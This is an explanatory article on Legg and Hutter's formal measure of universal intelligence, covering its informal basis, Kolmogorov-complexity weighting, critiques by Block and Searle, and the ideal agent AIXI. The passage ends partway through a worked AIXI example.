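# Universal intelligence: defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across environments

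## Informal definitions of intelligence and the ideas behind the formal one

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how intelligent an agent is. An agent is anything that receives perceptions and chooses actions, so the measure applies to a person, a dog or a chess program. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set it out at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent gets a high score if it can collect a lot of reward in many different environments, and simple environments count for more than complicated ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, still uses the theory. It places the theory's ideal agent at the far end of a scale of machine intelligence, beyond human-level AI and superintelligence.

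Legg and Hutter's formula is based on an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They defended this definition by collecting others from psychologists, dictionaries and AI researchers and looking for common features. Most of the formula follows from the informal definition, so it matters how well the collected definitions support it.

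### Why IQ tests and the Turing test were not enough

Legg and Hutter wanted one measure that would cover humans, dogs, flies and robots, as well as programs without bodies, such as chatbots and prediction algorithms. Psychologists use separate tests for children and adults. Separate tests work when the test-takers in each group have similar senses and surroundings, but they give no way to compare a fly with a chess computer. Choosing the tasks is also difficult. Some intelligence tests ask people to remember digits and do sums, which people once regarded as hallmarks of human intelligence but which are trivial for a machine. In *Measuring the intelligence of a machine* (2005), an interview with the journalist Cyril Fievet, Legg described human intelligence as a specific case of a more global concept, which he and Hutter wanted to define.

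IQ tests measure something real in people, since their results are stable over time and predict school performance well. But an IQ score is a comparison with other people. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first modern test, which compared each child with others of the same age on thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body and counting coins. The original intelligence quotient, which William Stern introduced in 1912, divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Psychologists have since dropped mental age and now place each person on a bell curve with an average of 100. Machines have no settled population to compare them with. Some outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the comparison group changes whenever the technology does, so Legg and Hutter wanted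 an absolute scale.

An IQ test also relies on the test-taker not having been built to take it. People's scores on verbal, spatial and reasoning tasks tend to correlate, and the psychologist Charles Spearman called this correlation the g factor, for general intelligence. A short test can therefore reveal a lot about abilities it does not measure. A program's abilities need not correlate in this way. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a hypothetical bundle of separate algorithms for continuing number sequences, spotting patterns in shapes and solving verbal analogies, which might earn a respectable IQ but be nearly useless at anything else.

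Another problem is that standard tests mostly measure what a person already knows and can solve in one sitting, so someone who learns fast but had little schooling may do badly. Some psychologists have tried "dynamic" tests, in which the tester acts as a teacher, setting a series of problems and giving feedback after each attempt. These tests take a lot of the tester's time, and the tester's bias can affect the results. Legg and Hutter pointed out that a program could do the tester's job when the subject is a machine. They took their way of setting the task from research on animals. Nobody can explain to a rat what it should do, so experimenters reward the behaviour they want with food. But when the animal fails, the experimenter cannot easily tell whether it could not solve the problem or did not understand what the problem was.

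The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The usual objection is that this tests humanness rather than intelligence. To pass, a machine has to hide how fast it does arithmetic and make occasional typing errors on purpose. Legg and Hutter cite a contest in which the judges mistook a human for a machine, and one judge explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

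In 2007, Legg and Hutter also objected that machines were far from passing an unrestricted Turing test, which made it a poor guide for research. That objection no longer holds, but the way machines passed has strengthened the complaint that the test measures humanness rather than intelligence. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games in which an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of games. When they told it only that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, the figure was 36%. The model and its knowledge were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from how it acted. In a later run with fifteen-minute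 chats and the same persona, interrogators picked GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time.

In these experiments, ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, did about as well (23%) as the language model GPT-4o with the minimal instructions (21%). Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games, while 61% included small talk. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," Benjamin Bergen said of the test in UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

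The philosopher Ned Block objected that a machine with no intelligence at all might pass the Turing test by looking up every reply in an unimaginably large table. Legg and Hutter concede that the same objection applies to any measure of outward behaviour, including their own. But their measure is about performance, so if a machine succeeds across a huge range of problems, they do not mind whether it uses a clever algorithm or a huge table. Anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on what happens inside the machine will disagree with them.

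### From seventy definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, list 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, one of which is their own. These five give an idea of the spread:

- "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." (Edwin Boring, psychologist)
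- "The ability to carry on abstract thinking." (Lewis Terman, psychologist)
- "The capacity to acquire capacity." (Herbert Woodrow, psychologist)
- "The capacity to learn or to profit by experience." (Walter Dearborn, psychologist)
- "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" (John McCarthy, AI researcher)

Legg and Hutter found recurring features in these varied definitions. Most describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, such as a situation, a problem or an environment. Many connect intelligence with succeeding or profiting, which implies a goal, although they rarely specify which. Many also stress learning and adapting, which implies that the individual does not know its surroundings completely in advance. An intelligent individual must therefore be able to cope with a range of circumstances that it could not fully foresee. Combining the individual,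 the goal and the range of circumstances gives the informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

Legg and Hutter's informal definition does not mention reasoning, planning, memory or language. A statement that 52 experts signed in the 1990s defines intelligence largely by listing such abilities. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of these abilities. A creature that could not plan would fail in many environments, so it would score lower even though the definition does not name planning. The definition also allows for abilities that humans do not have.

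Other definitions fit Legg and Hutter's less well. They argue that Terman's only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon equated intelligence with knowledge and the capacity for it, and they ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They take Woodrow's definition more seriously because it raises the question of whether a young child, who learns quickly but can currently do much less, is as intelligent as an adult. As a compromise, they treat intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. Their informal definition also doesn't accommodate definitions that require awareness, locate intelligence in the biology of the brain, or equate it with seeing order where others saw disorder, which an onlooker could do without acting. Nor does it include the limits on time and computing power that the AI researcher Pei Wang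 and others built into their definitions.

Goals are the main reason to doubt that Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition simply summarises the survey. The other two parts of the definition are fairly common in the list, but the word "goal", or an equivalent such as "end" or "objective", occurs in ten of the 18 definitions from AI researchers, in four of the 35 from psychologists (five, if David Wechsler's "act purposefully" counts) and in none of the 18 from dictionaries and groups. The AI researchers' wordings come very close to the final one. David Fogel wrote in 1995 of behaviour that adapts "to meet goals in a range of environments", and Ben Goertzel of achieving complex goals in complex environments. Psychologists wrote far more often about learning and adapting. Legg and Hutter in effect reply that adapting well or solving a problem requires some standard of success. This is a fair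 reading, but it is an interpretation of what the psychologists wrote, and a reader who started with learning as the central idea could have used the same list to support a different definition.

The mathematics of reward came before the published case that reward captures what people mean by intelligence. By Legg and Hutter's own account, their measure grew out of AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already defined mathematically, and out of a ranking of agents that he had constructed so that AIXI would come first. Their informal definition appeared, with "general ability" in place of "ability", in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), two years before they published their survey of definitions. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) again argues from expert definitions to a formal measure. This order does not show that the survey was an afterthought,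 since Legg and Hutter had been collecting definitions for years and the 2005 paper already appeals to them. They also give another motive in that paper, which is that the definition describes what they want to achieve in machines.

Legg and Hutter accept that it is difficult to call any definition of intelligence objectively correct, and they defend theirs as more concise, precise and general than its rivals. Their definition is therefore best regarded as a choice. The survey shows that it is a reasonable choice that many experts could accept, and it is especially natural for people who want to build capable machines. It deliberately excludes agents that have no objective. Legg and Hutter allow that such an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they set the case aside because its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That may be a good reason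 to leave goalless agents out of a test, but it does not show that they would lack intelligence.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter needed precise versions of "agent", "environment" and "goal". They used a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The environment sends the agent a perception, the agent responds with an action, and this repeats without end. Each perception consists of an observation, which is information about the situation, and a reward, which is a number that measures how good the agent's present situation is.

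The reward is there because the agent needs some way to learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one, and stating it in words would exclude dogs and most machines. A reward requires no language, and it can stand for almost any task, because the environment can give it for winning a game, solving a puzzle or fetching a stick. Every agent then has the same goal in the narrow sense of collecting as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense the goal changes with the environment, and the agent has to discover what earns reward in each one.

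Legg and Hutter use the Two Coins Game to show how an agent interacts with an environment. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they land the player guesses whether zero, one or two will come up heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is correct and gets nothing if it is wrong. The player is the agent, and the guess is the action. The environment is everything that supplies, tosses and pays out the coins. The observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is one dollar or zero.

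With two fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each. Guessing "one" in every round therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, twice as much as either of the other guesses, and no strategy does better. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so an agent that always guesses "one" earns half of what it could. An agent that counts the heads will eventually notice the bias and switch. Over the two versions of the game together, it earns more than the agent that always guesses "one", although it may lose a little in the fair version before it settles on a guess. The informal definition refers to a range of environments because a fixed strategy can be optimal in one environment, but an agent has to learn in order to do well in many.

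Formally, an agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions. Many authors call this rule the agent's policy, but the two are the same mathematical object. An environment is the same kind of rule, except that it gives the probability of each possible next perception. The value of an agent in an environment is the expected total reward it collects there. These definitions don't restrict what goes on inside the agent, which could be a learning program, a device that prints the digits of some number whatever happens, or a person pressing keys.

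As a simplification, the framework has all reward come from the environment. In people and animals, much of what works as reward arises inside the body, as pain does when someone touches a hot stove. Legg and Hutter say that a more accurate picture would have a separate goal system between the agent and the world. They keep reward outside the agent's control because an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which would make its score meaningless. They compare this to a person taking drugs.

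### Occam's razor and Kolmogorov complexity

A single score has to combine an agent's results across infinitely many possible environments. Some environments must count for more than others, because giving them all the same weight above zero would make the weights add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter decide which ones count for more by considering the agent's position. The agent does not know which environment it is in. Its only evidence is its history so far, which many different environments could have produced.

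Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But any other number could come next, because for each one, such as 58, there is a polynomial formula that gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 and then that number. People prefer 10 because "add two" is a simpler rule. They are following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Test-makers mark 10 as the right answer, so they treat the use of the razor as a sign of intelligence.

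Occam's razor can lead to disaster in a particular case. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note, and a player who answers "no" loses it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player will be saying "yes" every time. In the thirteenth round, the stranger shoots anyone who says "yes". A player who failed to notice the pattern might survive by luck, but few people would call that player more intelligent. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should consider whether an agent takes the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows, so it should reward the use of the razor on average. They do this by giving simple environments more weight.

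Legg and Hutter stipulate that a measure of intelligence should reward the use of Occam's razor, and they support this mainly by pointing out that people generally consider the razor rational. An agent that bets on simple explanations will do well on such a measure partly because of how they designed it.

To apply the razor to every environment, one needs a definition of "simple" that does not depend on taste. Legg and Hutter take theirs from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, a device that follows a fixed set of rules as it reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Some Turing machines are universal, which means that with the right program they can do the work of any other. For most purposes one can think of a universal Turing machine as a programming language that never runs out of memory. Having fixed one such machine, the reference machine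 U, one can define the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones as the length of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) := \min_{p}\,\{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here x is the string, p is a program written in zeros and ones, l(p) is the length of p in bits, and U(p) = x means that the reference machine outputs x when it runs p.

A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity, because a very short program can produce it by printing a zero a trillion times. For a trillion digits from tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no such shortcut, and the shortest program will be about as long as the string itself because it has to contain the digits more or less as they stand. There are too few short programs to produce most long strings, since each additional bit doubles the number of possible strings and each program produces at most one. Fewer than one string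 in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, since a string that needs a long program in one language may need only a short one in another. This dependence is limited because any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translating program. Changing the machine therefore adds at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every string. Another drawback is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so in practice one has to approximate it.

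The same idea applies to environments, so an environment is simple if a short program describes the rule by which it responds. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose rule a computer can calculate, which still leaves infinitely many. An environment that involves chance can still be simple. For example, nobody can predict the tosses in the Two Coins Game, but a few lines of code can state the probabilities and the payments.

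A complex environment is not necessarily a difficult one. Legg and Hutter imagine a world with intricate connections between what the agent does and what it sees next, but where the reward is always at its maximum. An agent would have great trouble predicting this world, yet it could get a perfect result by doing nothing. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because an agent applying Occam's razor is choosing between descriptions of the world it might be in, regardless of how easily it could earn reward there.

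## How the universal intelligence score is defined

Legg and Hutter combine value and simplicity into a single number for each agent:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu)$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and E is the set of environments included in the score. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The score Υ (upsilon) is the sum of the agent's values across all environments in E, each multiplied by a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity.

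### Why total reward cannot exceed 1

Rewards arrive over time, so "total reward" must be defined carefully. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds, the first agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer catches up after 640 rounds and leads from then on. Which agent did better depends on how much weight later rewards are given. If the game never ends, both totals grow without limit.

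The usual solution is to discount, which means multiplying a reward that lies i rounds ahead by γ^i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and as just over 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. An agent that maximises discounted reward effectively plans about 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead, which is 20 in this case. Legg and Hutter object that for every such horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They also wanted one definition of intelligence, and a free choice of γ would give a different definition for each value. They considered a discount of 1/i², under which an agent looks further ahead as it gets older, much as people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. In the end they preferred something simpler, and admitted only environments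 that never pay out more than 1 in total:

$$V(\pi,\mu) := \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

In this formula, r_i is the reward in round i, which is never negative, and **E** is the average over all possible interactions between the agent and the environment.

The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it pays a dollar for every correct guess and never ends. An admissible version could offer 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses "one" then has a value of 0.5, and an agent that always guesses "two" has a value of 0.25. Half of the available reward depends on the first guess, so an agent that needs ten rounds to notice a biased coin gains almost nothing by noticing. That agent would gain much more in a version that offered 1/1000 in each of 1000 rounds.

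Both versions belong to E, and each is weighted according to its own complexity. The cap therefore moves the trade-off between early and late reward into the environments, and their weights determine how much patience is worth overall. Some later authors prefer to keep the discount explicit. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), for example, puts it back into the formula to make clear that the sum is finite, but otherwise follows the same definition.

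### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter wanted E, the set of environments, to be as large as possible. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. A measure of general ability should reflect this difference, so it has to cover more than a fixed list of games.

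Legg and Hutter include in E only environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate, however complex those environments are. Without the computability requirement, E could contain every possible rule for producing perceptions. Most such rules have no finite description, so nobody could run them on a computer to test an agent, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn.

Some critics object that the real universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that no known law of physics is incomputable in the relevant sense. Quantum computers may solve some problems faster than ordinary computers, but an ordinary computer could compute the same things with enough time. If physicists did discover an incomputable process, computable approximations would still describe most situations very accurately. An agent that coped with a wide range of computable environments would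 therefore probably cope with the real world too.

One can also object that E is too large, since most computable tasks interest nobody. Genewein and colleagues suggest that critics could restrict E to tasks of present and future human interest, or just give those tasks more weight. They add that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the theorems about the ideal agent.

### How the weights work

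Legg and Hutter point out that infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight. The "No Free Lunch" theorem, which some critics took to show that universal intelligence is impossible, therefore does not apply. The theorem is that no method beats any other on average when all possible problems have equal weight.

Some bias towards simple environments is unavoidable. If the weights add up to 1, at most a hundred environments can have a weight of a hundredth or more, so every environment more complex than the most complex of these must have a smaller weight. The same reasoning works for any other threshold, but it does not show how fast the weights must fall, or that they must fall steadily.

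Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit because a bit has two possible values. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, 2^(−K(μ)) would be the chance of producing a particular shortest program for μ. They also choose a reference machine on which no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Since no value exceeds 1 either, every score lies between 0 and 1.

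The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome tying intelligence to performance in many environments but reject weights that favor simpler ones. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be true, and they point out that simple and complex things coexist, from elementary particles to galaxies. Galaxies are a weaker example than they seem, because something that looks complicated can have low Kolmogorov complexity if a short program generates it. Their main objection, that the belief lacks a foundation, is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter describe the weights as prior probabilities, and the formula provides no evidence for those probabilities. Their description also conflicts with a reply they could otherwise make, that the weights only express which agents deserve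 credit and make no claim about which worlds are likely.

Another complaint is that the weights should depend on difficulty. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) lists this among the recurring problems with turning the measure into a test. For Legg and Hutter, an environment is difficult if the simplest good way of acting in it is complicated. A complex environment can therefore be easy, like the intricate world that always gives the maximum reward. A simple environment can also be hard, since a few lines of code can multiply two large prime numbers and reward the agent only if it recovers them. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to descriptions of the world, but this gives some of the weight to environments in which every agent earns the same reward. Like exam questions on which everyone gets the same score, these environments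 do nothing to distinguish one agent from another.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments, because performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. A single 100-bit environment has a weight of less than 10^(−30), so an agent could fail in it and lose practically nothing. But there are a great many complex environments, and their total weight depends on the reference machine.

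### A worked example with three environments

Suppose E contained only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. A specialist does perfectly in the 8-bit environment and badly in the other two, while a generalist does well in the two simpler environments and poorly in the 8-bit one.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Weight × value | Generalist's value | Weight × value |
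|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 = 0.1250 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.8 | 0.1000 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 ≈ 0.0313 | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.6 | 0.0188 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 ≈ 0.0039 | 1.0 | 0.0039 | 0.2 | 0.0008 |
| **Score** | | | **0.020** | | **0.120** |

The generalist scores about six times as high as the specialist. The specialist's perfect result in the 8-bit environment adds less than a third as much to its score as its poor result in the 3-bit environment.

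The generalist's breadth only partly explains its higher score. If the specialist were perfect in the 3-bit environment instead, and still earned 0.1 in each of the others, it would score about 0.129 and beat the generalist. Being narrow is therefore a disadvantage mainly for agents that specialise in complex environments. Each environment's number of bits depends on the reference machine, so a different machine could reverse the ranking.

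Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote, that a single environment can replace the whole sum. In the example, a random choice at the start, hidden from the agent, would make this environment behave like the 3-bit environment with a probability of 78%, the 5-bit one with 20% and the 8-bit one with 2%. The generalist's expected reward would be about 0.75 and the specialist's about 0.12, which are their scores multiplied by the same constant. So doing well in a wide range of environments is mathematically the same as doing well in one environment whose rules the agent does not know.

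Alexander and colleagues proved a similar result about agents. An agent that tossed a coin at the start to decide whether to act as the specialist or the generalist throughout would score exactly halfway between them, about 0.070. An agent that combines others in this way can never score higher than the best of them.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding the results together assumes they are comparable. A reward of 0.2 for playing music counts the same as 0.2 for proving a theorem if the two environments are equally complex. The cap only sets a maximum, so it does not fully standardise the scale. An environment whose total reward never exceeds 0.01 can add at most a hundredth as much to a score as an equally complex one whose total reward can reach 1.

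### From a random agent to one that plans ahead

Legg and Hutter tried the formula on a series of simple agents to see whether the scores would rise as expected. The first agent chooses every action at random. It should have about the lowest score of any agent that is not trying to do badly, because it never exploits a pattern. Its score is still above zero, since some environments give rewards no matter what the agent does. Alexander and colleagues think that an agent that ignores its rewards should score exactly zero. They allow negative rewards, or punishments, so that good and bad luck can cancel out.

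Deep Blue is like the specialist in the example. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, so that environment has little weight, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else.

Legg and Hutter's next agent is a simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each combination of observation and action. It chooses the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. They argue that almost every environment has some structure that this agent could use, so it should score higher than the random agent. It should also score higher than Deep Blue, which misses even trivial patterns outside chess.

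To show what the table learner misses, Legg and Hutter describe an environment with two actions, "up" and "down", and nothing to observe. In round k the agent gets a reward of 2^(−k) if its latest action differs from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy is to alternate, but the table learner cannot discover this because its table does not record its previous action. Legg and Hutter therefore give the next agent a table based on the last two actions, observations and rewards. They say that this agent will exploit the pattern, but for that the table would have to group rewards of different sizes together, since no reward in this game occurs twice.

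The agent with the longer memory still considers only the next reward, which is a mistake in Legg and Hutter's other example, a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest, which gives a reward of 2^(−k−4) in round k, or climb, which gives none. In the round after a climb, it slides down whatever it does and gets 2^(−k). Resting in the first two rounds gives 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding gives 0.25. An agent that always rests gets about 0.06 in total, while one that climbs whenever possible gets about 0.33. An agent that looks only one round ahead will rest, apart from the occasional random climb. Legg and Hutter's last simple agent adds its estimates of the next two rewards, so it learns to climb.

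One can prove which strategy is best in each of these two games, but Legg and Hutter do not prove that the agents' overall scores, which are sums over infinitely many environments, rise from one agent to the next. They appeal to what is clear or holds "in general". A proof would have to account for environments in which the supposedly better agent does worse, and the alternating game may be one of them. After its first rewarded switch, the table learner favours the action it has just taken and repeats it about 95% of the time, whereas a random agent switches in half of all rounds. A longer memory can also hurt, because a bigger table takes longer to fill, and by then an environment may have given out most of its reward. The ranking is still plausible, since the more flexible agents can exploit patterns that the others cannot.

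Legg and Hutter say that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They do not know how high a human would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter suggest that some machine learning algorithms might score nearly as high. AIXI, the ideal agent, has the highest score by construction.

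### Where the goal is

The goal is part of the environment μ and has no symbol of its own in the formula. Genewein and colleagues describe the environment as a combination of dynamics (how the world changes and what the agent perceives) and a reward function. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are therefore different environments, although the pieces move the same way. In both, the agent aims to collect reward.

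The weights apply to goals as well as to worlds, because the program that describes an environment has to include the rule for giving rewards. Each bit the rule adds to the program's length halves the environment's weight. A goal that takes a long program to state, such as writing a good novel, therefore gets very little weight, even in a world that is otherwise simple.

The score also depends on whether an agent pursues the reward at all. Alexander and colleagues define the "dual" of an agent, which treats every reward as the original would treat a punishment of the same size, and vice versa. The dual can be just as good at learning and predicting, but on a measure that treats rewards and punishments symmetrically, its score is the negative of the original's. Legg and Hutter's informal definition refers to an agent's "ability" to achieve goals, but the formula measures what the agent does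 when someone else sets the goal. A capable agent that doesn't pursue that goal can therefore score badly, just as a chess master who loses on purpose gets the same result as a bad player.

Legg and Hutter make the goal system, which assigns rewards, part of the environment to keep the mathematics simple. They admit that a separate goal system would be more accurate, because the universe has no built-in reward for particular agents. A separate system would also answer the objection that the universe need not limit total reward to 1, because the limit would then apply to the goal system. Separating the two need not change any agent's score, but it would make it easier to give goals and environments different weights.

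### Block's look-up table and Searle's Chinese room

The formula depends only on what an agent does, so Legg and Hutter concede that Block's objection about look-up tables applies to it. Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test by using such a table. Its programmers list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one side's replies all make sense. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

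Nobody could build this machine as described, because by Block's rough count its list would contain about 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a machine that is merely possible is enough to refute the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly. The 2015 blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* calls the possibility of memorised behaviour the best argument against such tests.

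The argument also works against universal intelligence, even though many of its environments run forever. Mathematically, an agent is a table with an entry for every possible history. A finite table can score arbitrarily close to any agent. Finitely many environments contain nearly all the weight, and because the total reward in each is at most 1, an agent can expect nearly all its reward from them within some finite number of rounds. Programmers could write down what a brilliant agent would do in every situation up to that point, and the resulting table would score almost as high as the agent.

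Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". They reply that an agent with a high score by definition works well in a wide range of environments, however it does so. They also refuse to make efficiency part of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. So they cannot answer Block by saying that the table is too wasteful to count. Some researchers have proposed ruling out such tables by requiring a machine to have a compressed representation of what it knows. Block would regard this as a concession, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine.

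Block also considers the charge that he is merely giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He imagines Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but anyone who learned his method would stop taking the games as evidence of his intelligence. Block infers that the ordinary concept already distinguishes between having intelligence and echoing someone else's. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. That defence is of limited help to the universal measure, because a finite table's behaviour will eventually expose it when its entries run out, but by then there is almost no reward left to lose.

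Legg and Hutter's reply to Block mostly restates their definition. Block agrees that the machine performs well but denies that this makes it intelligent, so repeating that it performs well does not address his point. The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Block says he uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another, whereas Legg and Hutter want to compare degrees of ability. Their reply defends the score well as a measure of what a machine can do. But they also claim that the score can reasonably be called a definition of intelligence, which requires the further premise that only performance matters, and Block disputes that premise.

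Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that a program could give the right answers without understanding them. He imagines himself in a locked room, where people pass him questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. Using rules written in English, he matches the symbols by their shapes and passes other symbols back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. The usual response is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he would still understand nothing.

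Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects performance, the score already accounts for it, because the score covers performance in every well-defined situation. If understanding has no effect on performance, they say, it is of no practical concern, and it is not clear how one would define it. They treat consciousness, creativity and emotion in the same way. Searle answers the question of definition by pointing to the difference between how he reads English and how he handles the Chinese symbols. But his argument is directed at people who say that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, and he has no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still use universal intelligence to compare how well machines perform.

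## AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI is an ideal agent that Hutter first defined in 2000. No agent has a higher universal intelligence score on the reference machine that AIXI uses. AIXI builds on work from the 1960s by Ray Solomonoff, who showed how to predict a sequence by weighing every computable explanation of it, with simpler explanations counting for more. Hutter extended this method to an agent whose actions affect what it sees next, and combined it with the standard decision theory rule of choosing the action with the highest expected reward.

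### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI initially treats every computable environment as a candidate for the world it is in. Each candidate μ starts with the weight 2^(−K(μ)), given by the universal prior. After each perception, AIXI multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the perception. Candidates that assigned it a higher probability gain weight relative to the others, and any that assigned it zero probability drop to a weight of zero.

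AIXI then goes through every possible future course of actions and perceptions up to some final round. It uses the updated weights to work out how much reward each action would lead to on average if it continued in the best possible way, and it takes the action with the highest total. After the next perception it repeats the whole calculation. In symbols, its action in round t is

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

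Here a is an action, e is the perception that follows it, r is the reward contained in that perception, and m is the final round. The last term, μ(e_{1:m} ‖ a_{1:m}), is the probability that environment μ produces the perceptions e_1 to e_m if the agent takes the actions a_1 to a_m. "Arg max" means the action that makes the rest of the expression as large as possible.

AIXI calculates backwards from the final round. For that round, it averages over the possible perceptions (Σ) and picks the best action (max), then does the same for each earlier round, back to the present. Averages and maximums alternate because AIXI will see each perception before it chooses its next action. The formula needs no separate symbol for updating, because e_{1:m} includes the perceptions that have already arrived, and a candidate that gave them a low probability contributes little to the sum.

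### A decision worked by hand

Suppose there are only two candidates. Environment A has a complexity of 3 bits and environment B has 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. In the first round a lamp either lights up or stays dark, whatever the agent does. The agent then gets two pulls on a pair of levers. The two environments differ in the lamp and the right lever:

| | Environment A | Environment B |
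|---|---|---|
| Lamp | lights half the time | always lights |
| Left lever | pays 0.2 | pays 0.2 |
| Right lever | pays nothing | pays 0.5 |

When the lamp lights, AIXI multiplies A's weight by 1/2 and B's by 1, which gives 1/16 and 1/32. A was four times as probable as B and is now twice as probable, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

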